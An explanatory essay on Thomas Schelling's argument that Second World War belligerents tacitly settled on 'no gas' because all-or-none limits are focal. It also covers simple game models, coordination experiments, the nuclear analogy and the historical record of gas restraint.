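# Schelling's "no gas" example: tacit agreement on limits in war

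## What Schelling argued about gas and tacit limits

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who studied bargaining between adversaries and shared the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics. One of his most quoted examples is about poison gas. Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War, but in the Second, Germany and its main enemies did not use it against one another on the battlefield, even though they had negotiated very little about it. (Japan did use gas in China, against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind.) Schelling thought the belligerents had reached a kind of agreement without talking, and that this was possible because the rule was "no gas" rather than "some gas". Writers have since applied the example to nuclear weapons and, more recently, to artificial intelligence.

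In his argument about gas, Schelling mostly addressed which limit enemies can settle on. He said much less about why they keep to a limit once they have settled on it, which is a separate question but easy to confuse with the first.

The argument goes back to *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling, 1957), an article in the first volume of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The article became the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), a book that helped to shape game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), the game theorist Roger Myerson sums up the chapter's theme as "coordination". Only one paragraph of the chapter is about gas. Schelling reused it in *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966), with small changes and an added remark about the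 law.

### Agreement without talk

Schelling's chapter was about limited war, like the one the great powers had just fought in Korea without letting it become a general war. He wrote that limits need some sort of mutual recognition, which is hard to get in wartime because enemies barely communicate and a side that offers to talk may look too eager for terms. So he turned to tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach an understanding through actions and expectations, with little or no communication.

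Schelling began with a case in which nobody's interests conflict. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have no plan for where to meet. He can't just predict where she would go on her own, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The lost-and-found counter might work if the store has only one. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one so conspicuous that each side expects the other to expect it. He thought that finding one takes imagination more than logic and depends on who is looking. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might head for its centre, but if the plain were irregular, only people trained in mathematics would think of meeting at its centre of gravity.

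Unlike the couple, enemies want different meeting places. Schelling connects the two cases with the example of two parachutists who must find each other but both dislike walking. If the map shows one conspicuous spot, they both go there, and whoever landed closer walks less. The other may resent this but has no way to propose another spot, and agreeing on a place matters more to both of them than which place it is.

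In one of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each order their forces to a line on a map without consulting the other. If the lines overlap, or leave much empty ground between them, the troops will fight. The map has several roads but only one river, and most people who tried the puzzle chose the river. A road would have served as well, but nobody could know which road the other commander would choose. Schelling used the same river to explain where a retreat can stop. Troops who fall back to it can expect the enemy to expect a stand there. Once they fall back past it, no later spot stands out, and the enemy has no reason to think that any particular halt is the last. He saw the same pattern in bargaining over shares, where someone who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm, but someone who comes down to 49 will look as if he is still giving ground.

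### Why "some gas" would not do

Schelling listed four rules that would have allowed some gas:

- gas only against military personnel;
- gas only by defending forces;
- gas only when carried by vehicle or projectile;
- no gas without warning.

Schelling allowed that some of these rules might make sense and that many "might have been more impartial to the outcome of the war". But he objected that "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, which enemies who cannot talk have no way to settle. For instance, an army counter-attacking on its own soil might think itself a defending force while its enemy thought otherwise. Each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" left much less to guess. A wrong guess would look like a violation, and Schelling thought that failure on the first try might spoil the chance of any limit at all.

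Schelling concluded from this that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree, so an all-or-none limit has an advantage over a limit of degree. The parties may also have to accept terms that favour one of them, or that inconvenience both, because no other terms can make their expectations converge.

Schelling claimed less for this analysis than later users of the example sometimes do. He said it gave no new sense of how probable a tacit agreement is, only a better idea of where to look for its terms. He found two real wars that had stayed limited, the one in Korea and one in which gas was not used, more persuasive than all his reasoning. His paragraph on gas is a reconstruction and contains no evidence that any wartime government considered a partial rule and dropped it for fear of being misread.

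A further difficulty is that the belligerents did not have to discover "no gas" for themselves, as Schelling half acknowledged when he called the agreement "largely" tacit and "not without antecedents". The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 had condemned the wartime use of poison gas and of any similar liquid, material or device, and extended the ban to bacteriological warfare (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). It left states free to make and store the weapons. According to an introductory note in *Primary Documents* (1925), most of the major powers had ratified it before the war, but the United States and Japan had not. Britain reserved the right to set it aside if an enemy broke it. For a state with such a reservation, the ban was close to a promise not to use gas first.

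Schelling discussed the Protocol in the 1966 version, much of which Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces. He noted that all the European participants had signed it, but their signatures do not by themselves explain why gas went unused. In his view, the Protocol gave the two sides a ready-made bargain that each was free to honour, with retaliation in kind as the penalty for breaking it. That seems right about enforcement, but it leaves open how much the treaty did to make "no gas" the obvious rule in the first place. Schelling counted precedent among the sources of focal points, so an existing treaty against gas fits his theory well enough. But because the treaty was already in place, we cannot tell from the war whether the rule's simplicity alone would have been sufficient.

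### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers, not Schelling's, to make the argument about choice easier to check. Two enemies, A and B, must each adopt either "no gas" or one of the four partial rules, without communicating.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt "no gas" | 4 | 3 |
| Both adopt the same partial rule | 6 | 6 |
| They adopt different rules | 0 | 0 |

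Both sides would prefer any partial rule to "no gas", and the partial rules are also more even-handed, as Schelling conceded some might have been. If the two sides could talk briefly, they would pick one. If they can't talk and nothing distinguishes one partial rule from another, each can only choose among the four at random. They then match one time in four, and each gets 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 on average. If each can count on the other to see that "no gas" differs from the rest, both can choose it, and A gets 4 and B gets 3.

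A hint that pointed both sides towards the same partial rule would change the answer only if it made a match likely enough. Aiming for a partial rule is better for B only when the chance of a match exceeds 1/2, since 6 × 1/2 = 3. For A, who gets more from "no gas", the chance has to exceed 2/3.

Neither side needs to be certain that the other will adopt "no gas". Let s be the chance that the enemy adopts it, with the remaining chance split evenly among the four partial rules. B's average payoff is then 3s from "no gas" and 6(1 − s)/4 from any one partial rule, so "no gas" is better for B once s passes 1/3. For A the threshold is 3/11, or about 0.27. A modest suspicion that the enemy will settle on "no gas" is therefore enough reason to do the same, and because the enemy can work this out, the suspicion grows stronger.

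The result depends heavily on the zero for a mismatch, which represents Schelling's claim that one failure may ruin everything. If the two sides instead get another try with probability q after each mismatch, and keep choosing at random among the partial rules, the average result becomes 1.5/(1 − 0.75q). This is better than "no gas" for B once q exceeds 2/3 and for A once it exceeds 5/6. Enemies who could recover from a few misunderstandings might therefore do better to keep trying for a partial rule, and the case for "no gas" is strongest when they are unlikely to get another try after the first one.

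### Keeping the limit

This does not explain why a side keeps to "no gas" after settling on it. In the game above, nobody gains by departing from a rule the other side has adopted, but in a war, an army that uses gas by surprise could win a battle. Schelling's answer in the 1966 text was that the understanding was voluntary and reciprocal, and that only the threat of using gas in return could enforce it.

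A standard model of repeated dealings shows what that answer requires. Divide the war into periods. Let a period of mutual restraint be worth r to a side, a period of gas war w, and the one period in which it uses gas first f, where f is greater than r and r is greater than w. Suppose that first use brings gas war ever after. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the side puts on the next period compared with the present one. Restraint for good is worth r + dr + d²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − d). First use is worth f now and gas war from then on, or f + dw/(1 − d). Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which works out as

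d ≥ (f − r)/(f − w).

With f = 5, r = 3 and w = 0, a side will hold back if d is at least 0.4, meaning that it cares about the next period at least 40 per cent as much as about this one.

The formula also helps to sort explanations of restraint. If gas offers little that other weapons do not, f is barely above r, and almost any concern for the future is enough to prevent its use. With f = 3.2, d need only be about 0.06. The threshold also falls if retaliation would be terrible, because w is then far below zero. The weight d depends partly on whether a side expects to have a future in the war. As defeat nears, d falls, and once it drops below the threshold, the threat of retaliation no longer restrains the losing side. The model therefore predicts that the loser will use gas as a last resort. If a losing power has gas and is defeated without using it, either the model leaves out something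 that restrained it or the power judged that gas would not have helped.

The lack of any obvious stopping place beyond "no gas" makes the rule easier to choose, and it also helps sustain the rule by making a breach more frightening. Schelling suggested that sides may respect rules because, once a rule is broken, they can't be sure of finding a new one in time to stop the war from widening. In the model, this is a reason for w to be low. If the belligerents had a good partial rule to fall back on after a breach, so that w was 2 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67 and restraint would be harder to sustain.

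### From gas to nuclear weapons

Schelling's larger concern was the atomic bomb. In Korea the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China. The limits that held there, a river on the northern border and the line between atomic and all other weapons, fit his theory. Schelling (2005) recalled an odd example in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that their sorties could count as coming from North Korea.

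By the late 1950s engineers could build nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists argued that these were just another form of artillery. In an appendix to the 1960 book, Schelling granted that physical effects no longer gave much reason to treat nuclear weapons as a separate class. But he argued that they were still different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different", and that such a tradition could help limit a war just as a physical difference could. Because the weapons now came in every size, he thought a limit set at any particular size would be harder to maintain. He proposed a test in which people try to win a prize by separately writing down the same limit on nuclear use. He predicted that people who wrote simple, discrete limits would match others and that the rest would match few or none, but he gave no results.

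Schelling argued that governments could strengthen or weaken a limit that rests on expectations. Those that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons could blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons in advance, for example by using nuclear explosives to move earth in large construction projects. Those that valued the distinction could reinforce it by agreeing to suspend nuclear tests. In 1966 he added that if Washington had wanted to be free to use the bomb later, it would have had a strong case for using it in Korea even without military need, because doing so would have made the bomb an ordinary weapon.

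Schelling returned to gas in his Nobel lecture. In 1955 President Eisenhower had said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Schelling substituted "gases" for nuclear weapons in that sentence and observed that Eisenhower, as Supreme Commander in Europe, had never, as far as anyone knows, proposed such a policy for gas. If gas could be different from bullets whatever the quantity, nuclear weapons could be different too. Schelling also cited President Johnson's 1964 remark that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", and took it to mean that the years of non-use had themselves become part of the restraint.

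Schelling grew less certain over time about what a breach would do. In 1960 he expected that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would remove the main inhibition on using them in such wars, perhaps for good. In 2005 he said that nobody knows. Use might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have made the weapons acceptable by showing that they were effective. The history of gas gives some support to the first possibility, though he did not cite it there. Armies used gas heavily from 1915 to 1918, yet the limit held between the main European enemies in the Second World War.

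Bernard Brodie objected to comparing gas with the atomic bomb before Schelling made the comparison. Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale who, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), dropped sea power for nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. He edited *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) and wrote its chapter on military policy. In the preliminary draft, dated 15 February 1946, he noted that some observers took comfort from the non-use of gas when they considered outlawing the bomb, but he saw "little warrant" for treating the two problems as analogous. He wrote that one war proved little about the next, even for gas. Military planners had believed that high explosive and jellied petrol worked at least as well, both sides had masks and decontamination units, and neither wanted the blame for breaking the ban when it stood to gain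 so little. The atomic bomb, by contrast, could "scarcely fail to be decisive", and nothing could neutralize it. Brodie expected the pressure to use it to become unbearable once a major war began.

Brodie's objection has force on whether a limit will be kept, but it doesn't affect Schelling's point about how one is chosen, because "no nuclears" is as simple as "no gas" however powerful the bomb is. In the model's terms, Brodie held that f was barely above r for gas but far above it for the bomb. A decisive weapon might also end the war before the other side could answer, so that the first user never faced w. The threat of retaliation then restrains a side only if its enemy's means to retaliate are sure to survive the first blow.

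The later record does not settle the disagreement between Schelling and Brodie. Brodie had in mind a major war between two nuclear powers, and none has taken place. Schelling's examples of restraint, including Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, all involve an enemy without nuclear weapons. He attributed American and Soviet restraint towards each other to a different motive, the prospect of nuclear retaliation. The examples also pose a problem for Brodie, who thought a treaty against the bomb would be under far too much strain unless each side could retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union lost the war in Afghanistan without using the bomb, even though its opponents there could not have retaliated in kind.

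## Experiments on agreeing without communication

Schelling tried out his ideas about focal points by giving questionnaires to what he called an "unscientific sample" of people in New Haven, Connecticut. About 40 people, and often fewer, answered each question. They coordinated well when their interests did not conflict. In one game, partners won a prize if they both named heads or both named tails. 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them paired at random would match about three times in four.

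Games in which the players want different outcomes are closer to war. In one, players A and B again name heads or tails and win nothing unless they match. If both name heads, A wins $3 and B wins $2. If both name tails, the prizes are reversed. Sixteen of 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B players, although heads gave them the smaller prize.

If we pair these players at random, both choose heads with probability 16/22 × 15/22, or about 0.50, and both choose tails with probability 6/22 × 7/22, or about 0.09, so they match about 58 per cent of the time. On average, A wins about $1.66 and B about $1.25. If everyone had tossed a coin, each would have averaged $1.25, so the B players as a group gained nothing from the focal point and the A players took the whole benefit. It still made sense for each B player to choose heads, because, given the A players' choices, heads was worth $1.45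 on average and tails only $0.82.

The sample is too small to be strong evidence. If the B players had chosen at random, 15 or more of the 22 would have picked heads about 7 per cent of the time.

### Games with more alternatives

In heads or tails, the disadvantaged player has one definite alternative to hold out for. Disadvantaged players gave way more readily in Schelling's games with more alternatives. In one, three players called A, B and C each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three lists agreed, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players wrote ABC. One A, one B and one C player drawn at random would agree about 55 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 36 if each had picked one of the six orders at random.

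In another game, two players had to choose the same letter out of five, and one of them had proposed R before the organizer cut off communication. Eight of nine people in the other player's position chose R, even though it paid them only $2 and L would have paid $5.

The gas case seems closer to these games than to heads or tails, because a government that disliked "no gas" had several partial rules to choose from. The Geneva Protocol also resembled the proposal of R, because it had presented everyone with one rule before the war made talking difficult.

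"No gas" also had the advantage of being the status quo when the war began. Schelling tested whether people would coordinate on the status quo by giving one player a sheet with an X on it and the other a blank sheet. Each could leave the sheet alone or change it. If exactly one sheet ended up with an X, its holder won $3 and the other player won $2; otherwise, neither won anything. Eighteen of 22 people left the X in place, and 14 of 19 left the blank sheet blank, even though that could win them only the smaller prize.

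In the puzzle of the two commanders, who must send their troops to the same line on a map, 14 of the 22 players on one side drew their line exactly along the river, the obvious answer, and a similar share did so on the other side. The 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 ways to pair them across the two sides gave a match.

### When a signal gets lost

A focal point can also disappear when people are given more information. In Schelling's tax problem, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them. Each wrote down a share, and if the shares added up to less than $25, each had to pay the full $25. Seven of the ten people with the lower income and five of the six with the higher one chose the split of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. Schelling then added details such as family size and spending habits, and most people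 at both income levels proposed an equal split. The extra facts had given them other grounds for a fair division, but none stood out, so they fell back on the cruder rule.

In a later experiment with real money, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden dealt four cards to each of two players, who could share £10 if they held all four aces between them. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), reports the results. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, some players based their demands on the cards and others on equal division. Of those with three aces, 52 per cent demanded £5, 24 per cent demanded £6 and only 12 per cent demanded £7.50.

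This is a reason to doubt that belligerents could have found a partial rule on gas by thinking harder about what was reasonable. Differences such as those between soldiers and civilians, or attackers and defenders, matter, but each suggests its own rule. A government that takes all of them seriously may find it harder to guess which rule its enemy has in mind.

Schelling proposed a test that would offer participants a prize for separately writing down the same limit on nuclear weapons. They could specify the size of the weapons, who might use them, how often, against which targets and with what warning. They could also write "no nuclear weapons" or "no limits at all". Schelling thought the test would give an objective meaning to words like "simple" and "obvious", which otherwise depend on the theorist's taste, but he did not think it would prove which limits are stable in a war.

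It is unclear whether anyone has run the test. A version for gas would be just as easy to run, and its result is uncertain because "no limits" is as simple an answer as "no gas". The test would be more informative if the prizes were unequal, so that some participants did better under a partial rule.

### Unequal payoffs in the laboratory

Later researchers paid their subjects and controlled the conditions. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished several ways people come to give the same answer. They may share a preference for it, guess what others would prefer, or look for a rule that singles out one answer.

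Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, built on that work with open questions such as naming a city. They paid one group for any valid answer, a second for matching another person's answer and a third for giving a different answer from another person. People matched 31 per cent of the time when paid to match and 3.5 per cent when paid to differ. The first group measured how often people agree when they have no reason to try. There is no such comparison for gas. Two governments that each disliked gas for their own reasons would both have abstained without any understanding between them, so their restraint is weak evidence of a tacit bargain.

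*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports the most damaging result for Schelling. Players chose between two options labelled X and Y and were paid only if they matched. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so a random pair would match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then made one option better for one player and the other option better for the other player. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent with payoffs of $5.10 and $5, 46 per cent with $6 and $5, and 47 per cent with $10 and $5, all below the 50 per cent expected if players had tossed coins.

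The reasons for failure varied with the size of the payoff difference. At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. At $5.10, the players whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than the others, as if each side were deferring to the other. Wartime enemies are unlikely to defer to each other, so the results at $6 and $10 are more relevant to gas.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs cut to a tenth and with payoffs tripled. Larger sums improved matching when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. The sums were still small, but the finding counts against the argument that governments would concentrate harder because so much is at stake.

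*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) found more support for Schelling by making the game look like bargaining. Two players saw a grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Each separately claimed discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each disc lay nearer to one base, a cue for players to claim the discs nearer their own. In others the discs lay midway between the bases. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to win in games with two discs.

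| Values of the two discs | Discs midway | Each disc nearer one player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

Position helped a great deal when the discs were equal in value, less as they became unequal, and hardly at all when they were worth 10 and 1. Nearness probably made players see a disc as already theirs, in a way the letter X did not. Position also helped in games with four or eight discs, where there are far more possible claims. In Schelling's own games, too, having many alternatives did not stop people from finding the obvious one.

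One later experiment helps to explain why unequal payoffs make agreement harder. It used a game in which the same player gets more wherever the two meet, as when a couple chooses between two pizza restaurants and only one partner much likes pizza. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that these players agreed more often than players who wanted different outcomes, even when one stood to get 17 and the other 4. So people can accept doing worse than a partner, but they have more trouble agreeing when they would prefer another outcome and might still get it by holding out.

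Players do not seem to coordinate better when they are ignorant of each other's payoffs. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, although this could not help them coordinate.

A little communication helps players coordinate. Russell Cooper and colleagues had two players choose between an outcome worth 600 points to the first and 200 to the second, and one with those amounts reversed. Without any message, they reached the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a single non-binding message, they reached it 96 per cent of the time. But when two players had 90 seconds to see each other's claims to the discs and revise their own, they looked first for a division that wasted nothing and then for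 the most equal one. The position of the discs mattered mainly in deciding who got the larger share when no equal division was possible. This result suggests that focal points keep rather little of their force in open bargaining, though Schelling had expected them to keep much of it.

### What changes when the prize is a limit on gas

A ban on gas rarely suits both sides equally. Compared with a ban, a rule that only defenders may use gas would help an army waiting to repel a landing and hurt the army trying to land. Britain was expecting a landing in 1940, and Germany was by 1944. At either date, one side could have named a rule it preferred to "no gas", and laboratory players did badly in that situation.

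There are two reasons to think that gas was an easier case than the 10 and 1 discs. First, the advantage moved from one side to the other, so a government looking several years ahead could not be sure which rule would favour it. This brings the expected payoffs closer together. Second, the difference between gas and no gas is much easier to see than the difference between X and Y, which are deliberately arbitrary labels so that nobody chooses X out of a liking for it. Neither reason would have mattered much to a government that expected to lose the war within months.

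The games also assume that players care only about their own prizes, whereas enemies in a war may want to hurt each other. Suppose that B in the heads-or-tails game feels each dollar A wins as a loss of h dollars. Two heads are then worth 2 − 3h to B, and two tails are worth 3 − 2h. If h is greater than 2/3, B would rather nobody won anything than match on heads, though a match on tails would still suit both players until h reaches 3/2. If h is greater than 3/2, B would rather not match at all, so the players no longer have the shared interest that Schelling's argument depends on.

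Most of these experiments also pair strangers who play each game once and learn nothing about the other's choice until the end. Belligerents can watch each other for years, and can correct a misunderstanding or punish a breach.

Governments are also groups rather than single players. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close. This is mildly encouraging for cabinets and committees, but the members of each team shared the same prize, whereas a cabinet may have to restrain generals who want something else.

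The largest omission from matching games is the temptation to break a limit after agreeing on it. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) comes closer to including it, using data the researchers gathered alongside the 2013 experiment. A hundred people played the same games with discs under a different rule, which made a disc worthless if both players claimed it but still counted the other discs. Claiming everything could therefore never cost a player money, and it earned money whenever the other player left something unclaimed, but if both claimed everything, both got nothing.

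Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the game. In the games with two discs, this share grew as the discs became more unequal. Many of the other players claimed about half the total value, even though this meant giving up money if their partner was also holding back. Players had no way to retaliate, so fear of retaliation cannot explain this restraint.

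## Why gas was not used in the Second World War

The wartime rule against gas was less tacit than Schelling's account may suggest. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) records that Britain and Germany exchanged pledges at the start of the war not to use gas first. Allied leaders later added public warnings. In April 1943 the British embassy told Washington about a statement by Churchill on possible German use of gas. The State Department adviser James Clement Dunn (1943) wrote in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* that Roosevelt felt acting on it himself would serve no useful purpose just then. In June Roosevelt made a statement anyway, promising that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate in kind if its enemies did.

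These statements only confirmed a rule that both sides already knew, rather like the non-binding message in Russell Cooper's experiment.

The same governments prepared to fight with gas. The American stockpile reached 146,000 tons, twice Germany's and twenty times Japan's, according to American Heritage (1985).

Schelling's example concerns only combat. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers on an enormous scale while withholding gas from the battlefield. American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) contrasts Auschwitz with the absence of gas "in the field", but Japan did use it in combat in China.

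Italy had also used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and the Ethiopians, like the Chinese, could not retaliate in kind. The limit that held was therefore closer to "no gas against an enemy who has gas" than to "no gas", and it permitted some gas use. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, quote the Italian argument that Ethiopia was not worthy of "the rank of a civilized nation", and they suggest that many Europeans saw colonial wars as separate, with looser rules. A line between European and colonial war may have been conspicuous to European governments, but it is less simple than the one in Schelling's paragraph.

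### Leaders who wanted to use gas

In June 1940, when Britain expected a German landing, General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using gas against it. His subordinate Major General Henderson was appalled. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes Henderson's reply that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". Churchill sided with Dill and asked how much gas Britain was making each month. He later complained that the stockpile was growing too slowly, as the International Churchill Society (2022) recounts. General Brooke, who took command of the defences that summer, wrote afterwards that he had fully intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches.

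Schelling listed "gas only by defending forces" as one of the partial rules. Britain was ready to use gas against an invasion, as that rule would allow, but Dill seems to have seen this as a breach worth risking rather than a new limit that Germany might accept. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would actually have used gas against a landing.

Churchill raised gas again on 6 July 1944, when flying bombs were hitting London and he feared that rockets would follow. He asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study. He would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, but he thought it absurd to bring morality into the question. The planners advised against it. They expected Germany to retaliate, which would put the Allied armies in France at a disadvantage, and thought French civilians would turn against whoever had started a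 gas war. They also worried that the British public would resent attacks that its own government had provoked, whereas the Nazis could control the German population by force. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

In *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, Lewis (2013) credits the military for the fact that gas was not used. He notes that the planners' report left out moral considerations and relied on military ones, above all the prospect of retaliation. This describes their argument fairly, but some of their military reasons depended on other people's moral views. French villagers and British voters would hardly have cared who used gas first if they had regarded it as just another kind of shell.

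In the Pacific, the United States had the least to fear from retaliation. After the costly landing at Tarawa in November 1943, two American newspapers ran an editorial headed "We Should Have Used Gas At Tarawa". Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* described the public as still horrified by gas. According to the historian Barton Bernstein's *Poison Gas*, Generals George Marshall and Douglas MacArthur both wanted to use gas against Japan by 1945. Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence can't fully explain the American decision not to use it, because gas would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels and Japan could not have threatened much in return.

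The case is strong but not conclusive. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific might have started a gas war in Europe. After that, the United States had only about three months to overcome its own objections before the war ended.

### Incidents that could have ended restraint

The limit also survived several incidents that either side could have treated as a breach. During the invasion of Poland in September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed or injured several Germans. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to exploit the incident for propaganda, but General Halder, the army's chief of staff, blocked this.

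In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks: one by a bomber, two by artillery and two by armoured vehicles. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The commanders conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen but decided they lacked objective evidence of anything more, and they did not pursue the matter.

The worst incident involved the Allies' own gas. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas spread through the harbour water and drifted over the town. According to Legro, the raid killed about 1,000 civilians in addition to soldiers, and the contaminated air and water caused many of the deaths. Nobody has established how many of those civilians the gas killed. American medical investigators counted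 more than 600 mustard casualties among servicemen and merchant seamen, of whom 83 died, but they could not trace the civilians, many of whom had fled.

The Allies censored the news from Bari. When they realized they could not keep it secret, they prepared a statement that they still would not use gas first. They had reason to worry about how Germany would react. In a EuropeNow review of *Holding Their Breath*, Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy, Richard Overy notes the danger that an enemy who discovered gas stocks would assume the worst and strike first.

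At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German believed him. Legro dates this to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until January 1944. His source is the later recollection of a British propaganda official, so the story is less certain than those of Jaslo and Bari.

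British officials were just as reluctant to conclude that an enemy had used gas. Late in 1940 they heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and decided not to publicize any such attack. In 1942 they ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, partly because they thought India was vulnerable to gas attack. Legro says these reports left little doubt, while Overy and Dorsey say the Allies lacked firm evidence at the time. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used gas.

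In these incidents, the limit survived a suspected breach because the injured side wanted to keep it and chose the most innocent explanation available. This counts against Schelling's suggestion that a single failure might spoil the chance of any limit, at least when the limit is already in place. The rule's simplicity may also have helped the limit survive. When nobody is supposed to use gas, a lone gas bomb looks like a mistake, but under a rule that allowed some gas, it might have looked like the start of a new policy.

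### Fear, military fit and stigma

Historians usually combine three explanations, which Price and Tannenwald summarize as mutual threats of retaliation, a general abhorrence of gas backed by law and public opinion, and the armed forces' lack of readiness.

Fear of retaliation fits much of the record. It was central to Britain's 1944 decision not to use gas, and it is consistent with the use of gas in Ethiopia and China, against victims who could not respond in kind. The threat was real, since in 1943–44 the Royal Air Force drew up a list of German cities to attack with gas if Germany used it first. But fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. Overy calls this a paradox and says it returns us to the question of why people feared gas so much more than other weapons.

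Gas was not used in the first half of the war partly because it suited German military plans poorly. German commanders relied on speed, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and contaminated ground they meant to cross, as The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War* pointed out during the war. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that Germany did not have many of its newest agents in usable form when the war began, and that raw materials then ran short. He also says that the German army had no qualms about gas, so moral objections probably had little to do with its restraint in those years.

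Gas did suit some armies at some moments, which weakens this explanation. It slows an advance, so it is attractive to a retreating army. The New Republic asked why the Poles, the Belgians, the Dutch and the French had not used it as they were losing, and suggested only that they were unprepared or that Britain had asked them not to. After trials in December 1939, British experts called gas "a potential weapon of great value".

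Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that armies' unreadiness to use gas itself needs explaining, and that legal and moral opposition had kept them from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon. The same opposition had marked gas out as something that might not be used at all, which made a threat to use it so distinctive. They think this special status depended a good deal on chance rather than on the nature of gas, which is easier to defend against than most modern weapons. Governments banned asphyxiating shells at The Hague in 1899, before any existed, because they seemed to be giving up nothing. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare services exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and frightened the public into demanding a ban.

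The debate over gas at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is the most useful episode for judging Schelling's argument. A subcommittee of experts recommended a limit of degree, under which armies could use gas but not against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol.

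Governments had considered a partial ban but had not adopted it. They were free to talk at the time, so difficulty communicating can't have been the reason. According to Price and Tannenwald, delegates accepted the complete ban because they thought it neither new nor important. By 1939 "no gas" was the obvious rule, but only partly because it was simple.

Stigma also does not easily explain Germany's restraint. The German government was gassing prisoners, so it was not horror at poison that kept it from using gas on the battlefield. If stigma restrained Germany, it did so indirectly, through how its enemies and its own officers would respond.

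### Submarines and bombers

To explain why gas was not used, Legro compared it with two other kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit between the world wars. All three cases come from the same war, so differences in what was at stake can't explain why only the limit on gas held.

| Kind of warfare | Rule | What happened between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | No sinking of merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of those aboard | Germany had largely abandoned it by October 1939, Britain by spring 1940 |
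| Bombing | No bombing of undefended civilians and cities | Broke down between May and August 1940 |
| Gas | No first use | Held throughout the war |

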